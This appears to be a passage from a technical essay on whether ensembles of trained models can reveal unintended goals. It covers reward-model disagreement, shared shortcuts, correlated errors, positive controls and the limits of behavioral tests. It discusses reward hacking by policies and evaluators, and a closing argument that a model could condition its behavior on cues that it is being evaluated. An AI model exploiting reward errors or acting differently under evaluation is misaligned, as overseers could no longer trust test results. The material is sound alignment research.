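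A reward model that detected unfamiliar answers could lower its confidence on them. Eisenstein and colleagues recommend methods that explicitly measure how far an answer is from the preference data. They expect other approaches that ignore this distance, including dropout, to have the same weakness.

### Ten reward heads on one base model

Newer studies often use ensembles that take less compute to train. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) partly trained Gemma-2B-it, a small language model, as a reward model on about 50,000 preference pairs. They then froze the base model, added nine more output heads, and trained all ten on the same data. The ten heads had only 20,480 adjustable weights in total.

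The heads gave noticeably different scores to the same answers. The average variance across heads was above 4 on each of four sets of test pairs, which covered chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. If the heads differed only by constant offsets, they would all give the same gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores, but Banerjee and colleagues found that this gap also varied substantially.

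Differences in scale could explain it, though. If three heads favor the same answer by 2, 4 and 6 points, the variance of the gap is 4 even though all three make the same choice. A count of how often the heads preferred different answers would have been better evidence of an underdetermined goal.

The ten heads all use the same frozen features, so comparing them can't show what different pretraining would have produced. Training a single linear layer on fixed features also has no separate local minima, so with enough training the heads should make nearly the same predictions on the training pairs. Their disagreement must come from features the data don't constrain or from stopping training after only half a pass through the data, and the experiment doesn't distinguish these causes.

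Disagreement was still useful for controlling noise. Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 copies of the language model GPT-2 with a standard penalty and 80 with a stronger penalty where the heads disagreed. A separate reward model scored 29% of the standard copies below the original GPT-2, compared with 5% of the copies trained with the stronger penalty. The average scores of the two groups did not differ significantly.

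### Newer and cheaper ensembles

Several groups have looked for ensembles that require less compute than repeated pretraining. *UMM-RM* (2025) surveys these methods, which include multiple heads on a shared model, sets of LoRA adapters (small trainable add-ons), and averages of several models' weights. In one comparison it cites, LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of linear heads.

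There is also a theoretical case for ensembles. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a learned reward is close enough to the true one, the gains from training on it carry over to the true reward. It then derives how quickly an ensemble's average converges to explain why ensembles reduce reward hacking. But averaging can only cancel errors that differ between models.

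*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on math problems, basing its reward on several other models' evaluations of its solutions instead of on correct answers. The reward rose more smoothly than with a single evaluator, but in both cases it kept rising late in training while accuracy fell. The language model had learned patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators endorsed even though the solutions were wrong.

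### Does disagreement limit the error?

Methods that penalize disagreement depend on a link between disagreement and error. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, states this link as an explicit assumption:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[|\hat R(s,a) - R^*(s,a)|\big] \le f(\sigma_m, \sigma_h).$$

The left-hand side is the expected gap between the learned reward $\hat R$ and the true reward $R^*$ for action $a$ in state $s$. On the right, $\sigma_m$ is the disagreement among models, $\sigma_h$ is the disagreement among human annotators, and $f$ rises with both. If the assumption holds, low disagreement guarantees a small error.

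Singha uses it to reduce the value of uncertain actions. If $\mu$ is the models' average estimate of an action's value, the agent instead uses

$$\frac{\mu}{1 + \lambda(\alpha\sigma_m + \beta\sigma_h)},$$

where $\lambda$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the discount. In a simulated 10-by-10 grid with traps that offered a misleading reward, this reduced visits to the traps by 93.6% compared with a standard learning method.

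That result is weak evidence for the assumption, because the experiment partly built it in. The annotators were simulated, and one gave much noisier ratings at the traps than elsewhere, so human disagreement was high exactly where the reward was wrong. The models also estimated the future reward of each action, unlike reward models trained on preferences. Since they all learned from the same misleading signal, they could come to agree that a trap was valuable. Singha acknowledges that such an ensemble may reach "spurious agreement" and gives this as a reason to include human disagreement.

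The T5 experiments show that when all the members favor lists or overlong summaries, $\sigma_m$ can be small while the error is large. In that case, the bound on the reward models' error is either false or too loose at low disagreement to guarantee much. Adding $\sigma_h$ helps only if the annotators disagree about the same answers. If they all slightly prefer longer summaries, both measures can miss the error.

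Afrin and Shihab make this argument exact. Suppose reward model $j$ gives an answer its true quality plus an error $c + u_j$, where $c$ is shared by all $J$ models and $u_j$ is specific to one. If these errors are independent and average zero, and every $u_j$ has the same variance, then

$$\text{variance of the mean's error} = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

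The shared error appears only in the first formula. Five models with $\mathrm{Var}(c) = 1$ and $\mathrm{Var}(u) = 0.1$ have a disagreement of 0.08, and the variance of their mean's error is 1.02. Five models with no shared error and $\mathrm{Var}(u) = 1$ have ten times the disagreement, 0.8, but their mean is much more accurate, with an error variance of 0.2.

No statistic based on the same scores can detect an error that all the models share. If the true quality of some answers were lower and the shared error higher by the same amount, every model would output the same scores. Afrin and Shihab conclude that detecting a shared error requires outside evidence or further assumptions.

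Errors that the reward models share do more damage when the best answer is chosen from more candidates. For errors without extreme outliers, the expected amount by which the models' mean score overrates the top-scoring of $K$ answers is provably at most $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$, apart from any fixed offset, where $v$ measures the spread of the mean's error. Going from 4 candidates to 64 raises this limit by a factor of about 1.7. Adding more models lowers it only until most of the remaining error is shared. In one test, four reward models reduced the error only about as much as 1.5 independent ones would have.

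Disagreement among the models sets a lower limit on their average squared error, but even low disagreement sets no upper limit. For any answer, the models' average squared error equals the squared error of their mean score plus the variance of their scores. Suppose five models on a common scale give scores of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The variance is 2, so their average squared error is at least 2 whatever the true quality is. It is 2 if the true quality is 5, but 27 if the true quality is 0. High disagreement proves that at least some of the models are wrong, and it can help developers choose which answers to show people next.

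Measuring the shared error from outside is possible in principle but difficult. If a tester uses one stronger model as the standard, they can't distinguish that model's own random errors from an error shared by all the others. Two standards with unrelated errors would solve this, but related models may have related errors, and unrelated models may not measure the same thing. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families and found that the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Even on the math problems, where they could check the answers exactly, 80 pairs of answers were far too few for a useful guarantee, and they estimate that about 100,000 would be necessary.

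## When every model has learned the same wrong rule

All the methods described so far detect an underdetermined goal by finding models that behave differently. They miss it when every model in the collection has learned the same wrong rule. The models then agree on new inputs, and their agreement can look like evidence that the rule is right.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure. In an *underspecified failure*, the data allow several rules, and equally good models differ on new inputs. In a *structural failure*, the data favor the wrong rule, and a model has to learn it to reach the best held-out accuracy, so identically trained models share the defect. *Shared bias* is an intermediate case, in which the data allow both the right rule and a wrong one, but training nearly always finds the same one.

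### One classifier, three failures

D'Amour and colleagues mention a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied strongly on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they judged cancerous. The ink won't be there if the network examines a lesion before a doctor does. This network can illustrate all three failures, using invented numbers.

Suppose the doctors also felt the lesions and asked about the patients' history. Their ink marks then carry information that the rest of the photograph lacks. A classifier that uses the ink is right 95% of the time, and one that uses only the lesion is right 90%. This is a structural failure because training for accuracy favors the classifier that uses the ink.

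Now suppose the doctors judged from the photographs alone. The lesion's appearance then contains all the information they used, so either rule can reach 95%. If some training runs produce the ink rule and others the lesion rule, the cause of the failure is underspecification. If ink is so much easier to learn that every run produces the ink rule, the cause is shared bias.

| | Structural failure | Underspecified failure | Shared bias |
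|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the ink rule | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy of the lesion rule | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Rules learned in ten runs | Ink in all ten | Ink in six, lesion in four | Ink in all ten |
| Result on unmarked cancers | All ten models miss them | The models split | All ten models miss them |

Structural failure and shared bias look the same in an ensemble, but retraining without the ink can help distinguish them. If a developer crops the ink out of the training photographs and accuracy stays at 95%, the lesion was informative enough to support that accuracy, and the original models didn't use it because of a shared bias. If accuracy falls to 90%, the ink was probably adding information, although the lesion's appearance might just be hard to learn from the available photographs.

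Strictly speaking, only underspecified failure and shared bias involve an underdetermined rule. Under structural failure, the lesion rule is outside the Rashomon set at a tolerance of one percentage point, so even a complete search of that set would not find it. CoinRun is a case of shared bias.

### Experiments with several perfect cues

Several experiments train a network on data in which more than one cue predicts the label, then scramble the cues to see which one the network used. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) reports one in which each image was a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle. Images in one class always had a 0 above a car, and images in the other always had a 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks learned to classify these images with 100% accuracy.

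Scrambling the digits shuffled each network's scores between the classes, but scrambling the vehicles had essentially no effect. The networks had ignored the vehicles, even though one of them told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

The vehicles were a slightly worse cue than the digits, so Shah, Tamuly and colleagues also built artificial data in which all the cues were perfect. Each example had 50 numbers, any one of which determined the class. A single threshold separated the classes for one number, but for each of the other 49 the classes alternated across five bands, so a network needed four thresholds. They define a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces its decision boundary needs.

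Networks of three different types used only the simple number. Scrambling it reduced their score for ranking the two classes to 0.5, which is chance, while scrambling the other 49 left the score at a perfect 1.0. A network still used only the simple number when there were 249 complicated ones. When the researchers removed the simple number, networks trained on the same amount of data learned the complicated ones and reached 100% accuracy, so the alternative rules could be learned even though ordinary training did not find them.

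They also prove a version of this result for a small network. The training data have one simple coordinate, one coordinate with three bands, and $d-2$ coordinates of noise. After training, the weight on the simple coordinate is roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times larger than the weight on the banded one. This happens because one class occupies the middle band and the other occupies both ends, so the banded coordinate averages zero for both classes. A small first step toward using it barely reduces the loss, whereas a small step toward using the simple coordinate reduces the loss at once.

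This *simplicity bias* can make networks learn a less accurate rule. In another dataset, the simple cue was right 95% of the time and every complicated cue was always right. The networks still used only the simple cue and scored about 95%, and tuning four training settings didn't change this. A developer who trained ten such networks would take 95% as the best achievable accuracy and measure the tolerance from there, without learning that a perfect rule existed.

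*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) tested more familiar cues. In the training images, a simple object's color, size, shape and orientation were each enough to determine its class. For example, class 1 might contain small red squares, class 2 medium green ellipses and class 3 large blue triangles. A network's answer for a small green triangle then shows which cue it uses: class 1 means size, class 2 means color and class 3 means shape.

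All three architectures relied on color, and they were nearly 100% accurate when scored by it. When scored by any other cue, two of them were 33.3% accurate, exactly what a network that uses only color would get. The third, a ResNet, also picked up some information about size, shape and orientation. Ten random initializations of each network gave very similar results. When color was left out of the cues, the networks relied on size instead.

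The result was less extreme for photographs of faces. The networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, but none of these cues alone explained their perfect accuracy on ordinary test images. Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks also used a cue that nobody had labeled. A tester who checks only labeled cues can therefore miss one that the networks rely on.

To explain the preference, Scimeca and colleagues examined the space of possible weights. Settings that use a preferred cue fill far more of that space than settings that use an avoided one, so a random start is much more likely to lead to the preferred cue. This is also why retraining with new seeds adds so little.

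With other pairs of cues, training favors one less strongly. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line in their mazes with a green one, agents that differed only in their seeds split between the two cues. How often a collection of models reveals an underdetermined rule therefore depends on how strongly training favors one rule over the other, which a developer rarely knows beforehand.

### Other causes of a shared rule

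Ease of learning is closely related to simplicity. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) trained networks on images with a low-level cue and a more abstract one, and the networks relied more on the low-level cue. Learning the abstract cue alone took far more passes through the training data. The study suggests that a network learns whichever solution it can reach in fewer passes.

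Pretraining can make the same cue easy for many models to learn. If a pretrained network represents blue lines sharply and the edges of lesions vaguely, every fine-tuned copy will learn the ink rule first. The T5 reward models showed a related effect. They all had the same kind of pretraining, and they rewarded some of the same mistakes even when their pretraining seeds differed.

Models trained on the same data also share its gaps. According to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), standard image networks rely heavily on texture and largely ignore an object's overall shape. Shown a cat with the skin of an elephant, they answer "elephant". Texture is usually enough to classify the objects in standard datasets, so training on these datasets gives a network little reason to learn shape. (Animals can behave similarly. Once they associate a flash of light with food, they sometimes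 fail to learn a new signal that predicts food equally well.)

The labels can reward the wrong rule. In the earlier example of a model trained to judge code, suppose the engineer who labels the programs misses subtle bugs in 3% of them. A model that predicts the engineer's verdicts can score 100% on held-out programs, but a model that identifies every bug can score only 97%. More seeds and more data labeled by the same engineer will only make the models better at predicting the engineer's verdicts.

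### The argument from convergence

The forum post *Running many AI variants to find correct goal generalization* proposes looking for the right goal by running many slightly different AIs and seeing which interpretation they converge on. It calls this interpretation the "Schelling point", a term from game theory for an option that people choose independently because it stands out.

In the post's example, someone wants an AI to clear bowling balls from a room and asks it to "remove all spherical objects". Two AIs propose removing the balls, a third adds the lamps, and a fourth adds human heads. The wrong interpretations differ, so the shared one is correct. The post compares this to a set of calculators in which only the working ones give the same answer.

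A numerical example shows how strong this argument could be. Suppose each AI independently has a 20% chance of learning the right goal and an 80% chance of learning one of 100 equally likely wrong goals. The probability that two AIs both learn the right goal is $0.2^2 = 0.04$, and the probability that they share a wrong goal is $100 \times 0.008^2 = 0.0064$. If two AIs have the same goal, it is therefore the right one 86% of the time, even though most AIs learn a wrong goal. If three have the same goal, the figure is over 99%.

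But the calculation depends on the wrong goals being scattered. If the right goal still has a 20% chance, but 60% of the AIs learn the same shortcut and the other wrong goals share the remaining 20%, then two AIs with the same goal have the right one only 10% of the time. For three AIs, it is less than 4%. Adding AIs makes the shortcut look more like the Schelling point. The argument works only if the right goal is more likely than any single wrong goal.

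Models that fit the data equally well can still all learn the same wrong goal. When two goals fit equally well, the training procedure's bias determines which one a model is more likely to learn. In the experiments with digits and vehicles, all the networks converged on the digits, which would have been the wrong goal for a developer who wanted them to recognize vehicles. The post includes the caveat that some wrong generalizations could be Schelling points too, and that powerful AIs might guess that others exist and cooperate with them.

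A defender could reply that an AI trained on a lot of human writing has learned what people usually mean, which makes the intended goal the easy one. That may well be true for bowling balls. But the confidence then comes from what each AI has learned, and running many of them adds little.

The post's partial remedy is to give different AIs different wordings of the instruction, such as "remove all round objects" and "remove all sport utilities". This is better than a simple vote because each wording rules out some interpretations and so adds information about the goal, whereas another copy with the same instruction does not. For example, an AI that would remove lamps under the first wording has no reason to do so under the second. The post also takes two separate peaks in the answers as a sign that the instruction is ambiguous, which is the same inference we draw from a disagreement test.

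### Separate programmers, shared mistakes

Software engineers tested a similar idea decades ago. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer that most versions give. Some engineers also proposed treating agreement between two versions as proof that the output was correct, so they wouldn't have to check it. Both ideas assume that separate programs rarely fail in the same way.

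*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Every program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a trusted program.

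If program $i$ fails with probability $p_i$ and the failures are independent, the probability that at least two programs fail on the same input is

$$P_{\text{more}} = 1 - \prod_i (1-p_i) - \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \ne i}(1-p_j).$$

If the programs had failed independently, each at its observed rate, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of a million tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson observed 1,255 such joint failures. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

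Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. Yet about half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. Three points lie on a line if the angle they form is either zero or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of these. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities.

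Knight and Leveson suggest two explanations for shared faults, and both also apply to trained models. Some parts of a problem may be harder than others for everyone, and testing may remove the unusual faults but leave the shared ones. Selecting models by held-out accuracy could have the same effect as testing, by discarding models with odd mistakes and keeping those that share a shortcut.

Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of making inaccurate statements. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analyzed the faults and concluded that minor differences in how the programmers worked would do little to reduce shared failures.

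In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers. They used the original specification, five coding agents, 23 language models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting combinations, 48 produced programs that passed the first 200 tests. If these programs had failed independently, there would have been about 115 joint failures in a million tests, but there were 429.

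The most common fault was in computing the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. This fault appeared in all three languages and in programs by several agents.

Using different agents made identical failures somewhat less common. Among pairs of faulty programs from the same agent, 65% failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different agents. Voting helped much more, reducing the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three, and 68% of the trios never failed.

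Much of this improvement came from overruling one program that failed 10,469 times, more than all the others combined. A vote among three programs can overrule one that fails alone, but it can't correct a fault that two of them share. The worst trios still failed on 419 inputs. In each programming language, there were also exactly 419 inputs on which at least two programs failed, so these were probably the same inputs.

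### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Language models make similar mistakes too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both had answered incorrectly. On one leaderboard with 71 models, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random errors would have matched a third of the time, since each question had three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the two chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random errors.

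More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. On the first leaderboard, the study's regression predicts a match rate of 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate, the predicted rate rises to 74%. Coming from the same company adds only about two percentage points.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. After they corrected for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, similarity again rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend.

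Errors in the answer key might explain some of this agreement. If the key is wrong, two accurate models may both give the true answer and both be marked wrong. Such questions would make up a larger share of the best models' apparent errors. They probably don't explain all of the agreement, since less accurate models also matched well above chance.

A legal benchmark shows how shared errors limit voting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 questions with four options each. When models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. (This average overstates the overlap if it includes questions that only one model missed.) A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at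 least one model was right.

Majority voting did help, so Manrique and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that it doesn't. The models' average accuracy was about 75%, and the vote beat that by almost ten points. Only four models beat the vote, so someone who didn't know which model was best would have gained from voting. But if 15 models with these accuracies had made independent errors, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time, so shared errors removed more than half of the possible gain.

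Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove that adding models can't remove this kind of error. They consider yes-or-no questions on which every model has the same accuracy $\alpha$. In their model of the errors, model $j$ answers incorrectly when

$$\sqrt{\rho}\,U + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\xi_j$$

falls below a threshold. $U$ is a random factor that affects all the models on a question, $\xi_j$ affects only model $j$, and $\rho$ sets how much the common factor matters. Like the reward models' shared error, $U$ doesn't average out as the number of models grows, so the error rate of the best possible combination approaches

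$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each model is wrong 20% of the time and $\rho = 0.5$, even infinitely many models will be wrong 12% of the time. With $\rho = 0.8$, the figure is 17%.

All these results concern factual errors, which bear on goals only by analogy. A model may answer a question about Colombian law incorrectly because it lacks the information, but a model with an unintended goal may do something other than what people want even when it has fully accurate information about what they want. The error rates and match rates therefore don't transfer to goals. The mechanism may transfer, because models that learned from similar data in similar ways could learn the same unintended goal for the same reason that they learn the same falsehood.

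### Where independence can come from

Knight and Leveson note that hardware engineers work out which failures their designs could have in common and change the designs to prevent them, rather than relying on chance to make the designs fail differently. For trained models, this means identifying the likely cause of a shared failure and varying it between models.

Changing the seed removes none of the causes described above. Changing the architecture can add some diversity, but the evidence is discouraging. Color was the dominant cue in all three architectures that Scimeca and colleagues tried, as were digits in all four networks trained on digits and vehicles. Goel and colleagues found that switching to Mamba, which is quite different from the usual language model design, may not be enough to make errors more diverse. There are exceptions, such as the task from CIFAR-10 on which a fully connected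 network and a ResNet-18 tended to learn different shortcuts. Trying a second architecture is reasonable, but agreement between two architectures is only slightly more reassuring than agreement within one.

Different pretraining data should help more in principle, because it can change which cues are easy to learn. None of these studies varied the pretraining data alone, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Using models from different companies is a poor substitute, because they may share much of their training text, or even be the same model under different names. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though no public statement links the two.

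Hiding a suspected cue is more direct. Training one classifier on the original photographs and another on copies without the ink would produce two models that must use different information. If they are equally accurate on their own held-out data, their disagreement on new photographs shows what the original training did not determine. Training models to disagree on purpose can sometimes find the second rule even when no one has identified the cue. Neither approach helps much with a structural failure, where the intended rule fits the data less well than the wrong one.

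Changing the data can remove the wrong rule's advantage. In *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, adding false patterns to the low-level cue led the network to also use the abstract cue. For the skin classifier, a developer could collect photographs taken before the doctors drew on the skin. Data from several hospitals would also help if their doctors have different habits, because a rule based on ink would then fail at some hospitals.

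When the labels reward the wrong thing, the developer needs different supervision. In the coding example, running the programs on thorough tests would expose bugs that the engineer missed. A second engineer would help only if they caught different bugs, and the launch-interceptor experiment suggests that two people working separately may overlook the same ones. Language-model judges have a similar weakness. Goel and colleagues found that such judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for the models' accuracy.

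Fixing the data is harder when the shortcut is nearly universal. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared several ways to correct image classifiers that had learned a shortcut. The most consistently effective method, which Bender had helped develop, added *counterfactual* training images, copies edited just enough to change the classifier's answer. Most of the others needed labels showing which images contained the misleading cue, which developers rarely have. An automated tool for finding such images worked poorly when exceptions to the shortcut were very rare. The held-out data contained the same shortcut and few exceptions, so a developer who tried every method would still have had trouble telling which had worked.

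## What a result permits and how to settle an open goal

Suppose ten agents behave alike on every stress test. This is stronger evidence that training can produce only one rule if the tests were likely to expose any second rule. If the agents behave differently, their developers have to work out what the agents disagree about and ask someone who can resolve it.

### What agreement rules out

If each independent training run finds an alternative rule with probability $p$, then $n$ runs all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$.

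| Chance that one run finds the rule | Chance that ten runs all miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 0% | 100% | No number is enough |

Developers don't know $p$, but they can use the formula in reverse. If 26% of runs would produce a given rule, there is still about a 5% chance that none of ten runs will produce it. Ten agreeing models are therefore good evidence only against alternatives that training would produce in more than 26% of runs.

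The formula assumes independent runs. Developers who fine-tune each of five pretrained models five times have 25 models, but if pretraining determines which rule a model learns, they have only five independent chances to find the alternative. If the alternative has a 5% chance of appearing in each independent run, they would miss it 77% of the time, compared with 28% for 25 independent runs.

The test inputs matter as much as the number of runs. If the inputs have a 50% chance of including one on which the rules differ, 59 runs have only a 48% chance of revealing a rule that 5% of runs learn.

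### Planting a known ambiguity

A *positive control* measures this sensitivity directly by using a case with a known ambiguity. In CoinRun, the tester could put a blue gem beside the coin in every training level, so that "reach the gem" also earns full reward, then train the usual number of agents and run the usual tests. If every agent follows the coin when the two objects are apart, the procedure has failed to detect the ambiguity.

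*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) provides an image protocol in which the reliability of the planted cue can be adjusted. Each image has an object and a texture, which indicate the same class with probability $p$ during training. On test images where they conflict, the tester records how often a model chooses the object's class or the texture's. Other test images weaken one of the two cues. When $p$ is 1, the training data doesn't distinguish the two rules at all. Lowering $p$ tests how much contrary evidence the data can contain before the procedure stops finding the second rule.

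The strength of the planted cue affects how much the models disagree. In *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025) trained ensembles of three networks to sort handwritten digits into three groups, and colored the training images by group. When tested on uncolored zeros, a digit absent from training, the networks gave confident but conflicting answers for most images. The conflict was weaker when the cue was a single colored pixel. When every training image had the pixel, the networks began to agree again as training continued. A tester who planted only the full-image color would overestimate how well the procedure detects subtle cues.

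This experiment also shows why a positive control needs test images that contain both cues. All three networks may have learned to use color and then guessed differently when color was missing. Images in which color and shape conflict would show whether any had learned to use shape.

Planting an ambiguity fairly is harder than it looks. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) describes a program that planted flaws in research papers by adding sentences that named them. The detector searched for the same phrases, so it found 100% of the flaws. The researchers then switched to deleting evidence or rewriting sections without using those phrases. A disagreement test has the same weakness if the person who plants the gem also chooses the test levels, so someone who doesn't know about the gem should choose them.

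*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (Liu and Yang, 2026) is a good template, although it tested an auditor rather than an ensemble. Liu and Yang took 8 models that predict how patients fare after a stroke and made 24 flawed copies, for example by reversing the effect of a known risk factor. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, audited all 32 models three times each by querying their predictions. Its instructions didn't mention planted flaws, and Liu and Yang set the rules for judging its reports before the first audit.

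The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits, or 96%. It audited each of 24 models three times, and the three audits always agreed, so all three misses came from one model and there are effectively only 24 cases. Liu and Yang's 95% interval, 80% to 99%, allows for this. The auditor also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the check, mostly because they described real but small effects.

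A disagreement test also needs a measured false alarm rate. The tester can train more collections of models on data that settle the planted ambiguity, for instance by separating the coin from the gem in many levels, and count how often the test still reports an open goal. Estimating either this rate or the sensitivity takes a fair number of trials. If the test finds 18 of 20 planted ambiguities, its estimated sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 70% to 97%.

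These rates determine how reassuring agreement should be. Suppose the developers think there is a 50% chance that the goal is open, and the procedure raises a false alarm in 20% of cases where it isn't. If the procedure detects 90% of open goals, finding no disagreement lowers the chance to 11%. If it detects only 40%, finding no disagreement lowers the chance only to 43%. The planted ambiguities also have to resemble the real one, which is hard to ensure when nobody knows what the real one is.

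### When disagreement estimates error

By Jordan's theorem, two training runs disagree on average as often as one of them is wrong, provided that each label is correct as often as the runs choose it. An ensemble that meets this condition is *calibrated*. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, tested how closely the two rates match in practice. They trained pairs of image classifiers identically except for random choices and compared their answers on unlabeled images. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, networks with different starting weights were wrong on 33.7% of the images on average and disagreed on 30.7%.

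A yes-or-no task shows why calibration makes the rates equal. Let $q$ be the share of runs that answer "yes" to some group of inputs. Two random runs disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$. If the ensemble is calibrated, "yes" is correct for a share $q$ of these inputs, and $1-q$ of the runs get them wrong. "No" is correct for the rest, and $q$ of the runs get those wrong. The average error is therefore

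$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q),$$

which is the same as the disagreement. With $q = 0.8$, both are 32%.

Calibration fails when all the runs learn the same wrong rule. If every skin-lesion classifier relies on surgical ink and the test photographs show unmarked cancers, all the runs label them "benign", so $q$ is 1 for that label and the disagreement is 0. Calibration would require every lesion to be benign, but they are all cancers, so the error is 100%.

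Jiang and colleagues prove that the gap between disagreement and error can't exceed a measure of calibration error. However, Kirsch and Gal (2022) point out in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that measuring calibration on new data requires labels, and a developer who has labels can measure the error directly. Using 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10, they also found that calibration got worse as disagreement increased and when the images came from a different source. Still, Jiang and colleagues found that disagreement and error in pretrained networks were approximately equal for most changes between photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, but not for three, including the change from photographs to sketches.

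*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) estimates accuracy from an observed pattern instead of assuming calibration. For many neural networks and datasets, plotting accuracy on new data against accuracy on familiar data gives a straight line, and plotting the agreement between pairs of models gives nearly the same line. Suppose one pair agrees on 95% of familiar inputs and 80% of new ones, and another pair agrees on 90% and 70%. The line through these points predicts 74% accuracy on new data for a model with 92% accuracy on familiar data. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) adapts the method to large pretrained models.

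The method's developers don't claim that the pattern is universal, and they suggest checking that the agreement forms a line. A collection of models that all use ink could pass this check. They would agree almost completely on unmarked lesions, and the line would predict high accuracy. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that agreement ranks models well even on two shifted datasets where calibration fails, with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.98. But a good ranking can still fail to reveal an error that every model makes.

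A method that deliberately looks for a dissenting model depends less on which models ordinary training finds. It trains a *critic* to agree with the original model on familiar data and disagree with it as much as possible on new data. If the critic disagrees with the model on 3% of familiar inputs and 43% of new ones, its disagreement rises by 40 percentage points. If the model has 5% error on familiar data, its error on new data is then at most 45%, apart from sampling error, provided that the correct rule's disagreement with the model doesn't rise by more than the critic's.

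That proviso fails if the critic's training stops short of the largest possible disagreement. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove that earlier training losses, including the one used in the Detectron, can have this flaw even when training minimizes them perfectly. They found a larger difference with their own loss in almost 80% of the cases they tested. But a very flexible critic can disagree almost anywhere and make the limit too high to be useful.

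### Models that no behavioral test can separate

All these methods test behavior in a limited set of situations. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) argues that such tests cannot distinguish between models that act alike under them, even if the models' alignment differs.

In this argument, a hypothesis $\theta$ specifies how a model would act in every possible situation. An evaluation can produce only certain interactions, which form the set $H_E$. The model may also notice a cue $z$ that is more common during evaluation than at other times. The theorem has three assumptions:

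- The evaluator sees behavior only within the finite set $H_E$.
- A model's behavior may depend on the cue $z$.
- There are two hypotheses, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, that give the same behavior throughout $H_E$ and different behavior elsewhere.

If the two hypotheses lead to the same actions after every interaction in $H_E$, then every possible set of test results has the same probability under both. No analysis of the results can tell the hypotheses apart, and repeating the same tests doesn't help.

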